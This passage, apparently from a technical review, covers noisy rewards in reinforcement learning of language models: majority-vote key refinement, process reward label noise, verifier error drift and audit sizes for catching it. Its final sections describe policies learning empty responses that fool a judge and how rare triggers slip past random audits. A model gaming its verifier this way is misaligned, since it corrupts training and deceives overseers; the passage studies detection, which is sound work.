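- A straight line fitted to the recorded shares rises by more than 0.05 per epoch.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has been the majority most often so far.

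Suppose the key for a question is 15, but the model's majority answer is 12 in every epoch. Over five epochs, 12 appears in 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the eight attempts. The line fitted to its share of attempts rises by 0.075 per epoch, so 12 becomes the new key. The published rule checks its conditions again in every epoch and uses the original key when they aren't met. The line is fitted to the whole history and flattens once the share stops rising, so the original key can eventually return.

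The method works if training on questions with correct keys also makes the model better at the others. In the theory, the right answer must start out more likely than the wrong key, and the share of wrong keys must be below

γG₁ / (γG₁ + G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the average sizes of the advantages on questions with correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how strongly learning carries over between questions. If G₁ = G₂ and γ = 0.5, the limit is one third. Above the limit, the theory predicts that the wrong answers take over.

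Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, where the untrained model scored 24.8%:

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, refined | Active, plain GRPO | Active, refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 0.3 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 0.5 | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
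| 0.7 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 0.9 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement helped in all ten settings, by an average of 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 for active ones. As noise increases, the gains with active keys fall from 5.8 to 1.7 and then rise to 6.4, which suggests that the individual figures vary a lot by chance. With 90% active wrong keys, refinement only returned the model to about its starting performance.

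The original keys are still useful when half of them are wrong. In that case, refinement reached 41.9% or 44.9%, while a method that ignores the keys and trains only on majority answers reached 36.9%. The two conditions together selected majority answers that were right more than 90% of the time, and removing either condition lowered this by about 20 points.

The method can't detect when the majority is consistently wrong. If 15 were the right answer to the question above, the same eight attempts per epoch would replace a correct key with a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and 73.33% of questions from AIME 2024, a harder competition. In another study, a model trained only on its own majority answers, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

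### Step labels that depend on who finishes the solution

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Human step labels are expensive, so developers often label steps automatically. They have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step, and label the step correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer.

The error rates of these labels depend on the model that finishes the solutions. Suppose it makes eight attempts. If it repairs a wrong step 10% of the time, the FPR is the chance of at least one success, 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. A stronger model that repairs the step 30% of the time raises the FPR to 0.94. But a stronger model also lowers the FNR. If the model finishes correctly from a good step 10% of the time, the FNR is 0.43, while a success rate of 30% gives 0.06. More attempts also lower the FNR and raise the FPR.

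In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the two errors separately. For false positives, they use a language model to judge each successful attempt. If a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the attempt counts as a failure for that step. For the remaining errors, mainly false negatives, they train a process reward model and use it to rescore every step. If the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, it replaces the label. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

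One example solution includes a step that treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A model trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it 35.8. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the average F1 score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling.

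The practical gain was smaller. Xie and colleagues used the models to choose the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9%, but taking the most common answer gave 75.8%.

The judge detects only explicit corrections, so it can miss an attempt that reaches the right answer without mentioning the earlier mistake. The relabelling stage relies on the model's own confidence, and no disagreement arises when the model confidently makes the same mistake as the labels. All the labels come from one fixed model, and Xie and colleagues did not use their reward model in reinforcement learning, where the policy would keep changing.

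### Why the rates need measuring again

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how much a verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. They had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. These rates correspond to the false-positive rates of 0.32 and 0.83 that Gupta and Joshi report.

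Zhou and colleagues included only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, so weaker and stronger models were judged on the same problems. Their explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In a separate check using another language model, such surface errors became less common as models improved.

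The FNR depended more on the problem. Verifiers tended to work out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems 39.1% of the false negatives involved a mistake in the verifier's solution. A developer therefore needs to re-estimate the FPR when the policy improves and the FNR when the questions get harder.

Nobody has measured this drift directly during reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer. The strongest evidence during training comes from artificial faults, such as the near-miss experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where the FPR rose to almost 1. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, which would reveal a change too late to prevent any damage.

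### How many checks does an audit need?

The appeals mechanism of Cai and colleagues tracks the FNR by rechecking rejected answers. To track the FPR, an auditor must collect wrong answers from the current policy and count how many the verifier accepted.

Suppose the FPR was 1% and has risen to 10%. One simple rule is to examine 52 wrong answers and raise an alarm if the verifier accepted three or more. From the binomial distribution, the chance of an alarm is

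1 − Σ C(52, k) × FPRᵏ × (1 − FPR)⁵²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1 and 2

The audit raises an alarm 90% of the time when the FPR is 10% and 1.5% of the time when it is still 1%. A smaller audit of 35 wrong answers, which raises an alarm at two false positives, detects the rise 88% of the time but gives a false alarm 4.8% of the time.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so finding 52 wrong ones takes about 104 trusted checks if half the answers are wrong. If the policy has improved and only one answer in ten is wrong, it takes about 520. Repeating the audit also makes a false alarm more likely. If the FPR stays at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 audits is about 27%, so an alarm should lead to a larger audit before anyone changes the training.

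An audit of this size estimates only the overall rate. To detect the same rise in each of 20 kinds of answer, the auditor would need 52 wrong answers of each kind, or 1,040 in total.

### Rare triggers

An overall rate can also look normal while the policy starts to find a trigger. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the empty responses that can fool a judge were initially only about one in 9,200 answers. A random audit of 300 answers would have had a 3% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance would have required checking about 27,500 answers.

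Training involves far more answers than an audit does. At 256 answers per step, a policy that kept producing these responses at the same rate would write about 14 of them in 500 steps. If the verifier accepts some of them and ordinary attempts usually fail, each accepted one makes the next more likely. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, distinguishes using a verifier to choose among existing examples, where its errors average out, from using it as a training reward. In training, the policy moves toward inputs that the verifier scores wrongly, and one rare region of such inputs can make the score unusable.

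Repeated audits are more likely to catch the trigger once it starts to spread. Suppose its odds double every 20 steps. Its share of answers then grows from one in 9,200 to 1% in about 130 steps, and reaches half in about another 130. At 1%, a random audit of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including the trigger. Auditing every 50 steps would therefore probably find it well before it reached half of all answers, while a single audit at the start would almost certainly miss it. If the trigger spread faster, the audits would have to be closer together.

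Auditors can also choose which answers to check. Those that contain phrases that have recently become more common, or that earn unusually high rewards, are more likely to reveal a trigger than random ones. Gupta and Joshi report a study of self-generated rewards in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

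Targeted checks exaggerate the overall error rate unless the auditor adjusts for the selection. If the auditor checks one in ten of the suspicious answers and one in 1,000 of the rest, each checked suspicious answer should count as ten answers and each of the other checked answers as 1,000. The estimated FPR is then the weighted number of accepted wrong answers divided by the weighted number of all wrong answers. But the few checks with a weight of 1,000 can make this estimate very noisy, so the auditor still needs a reasonable number of random checks.
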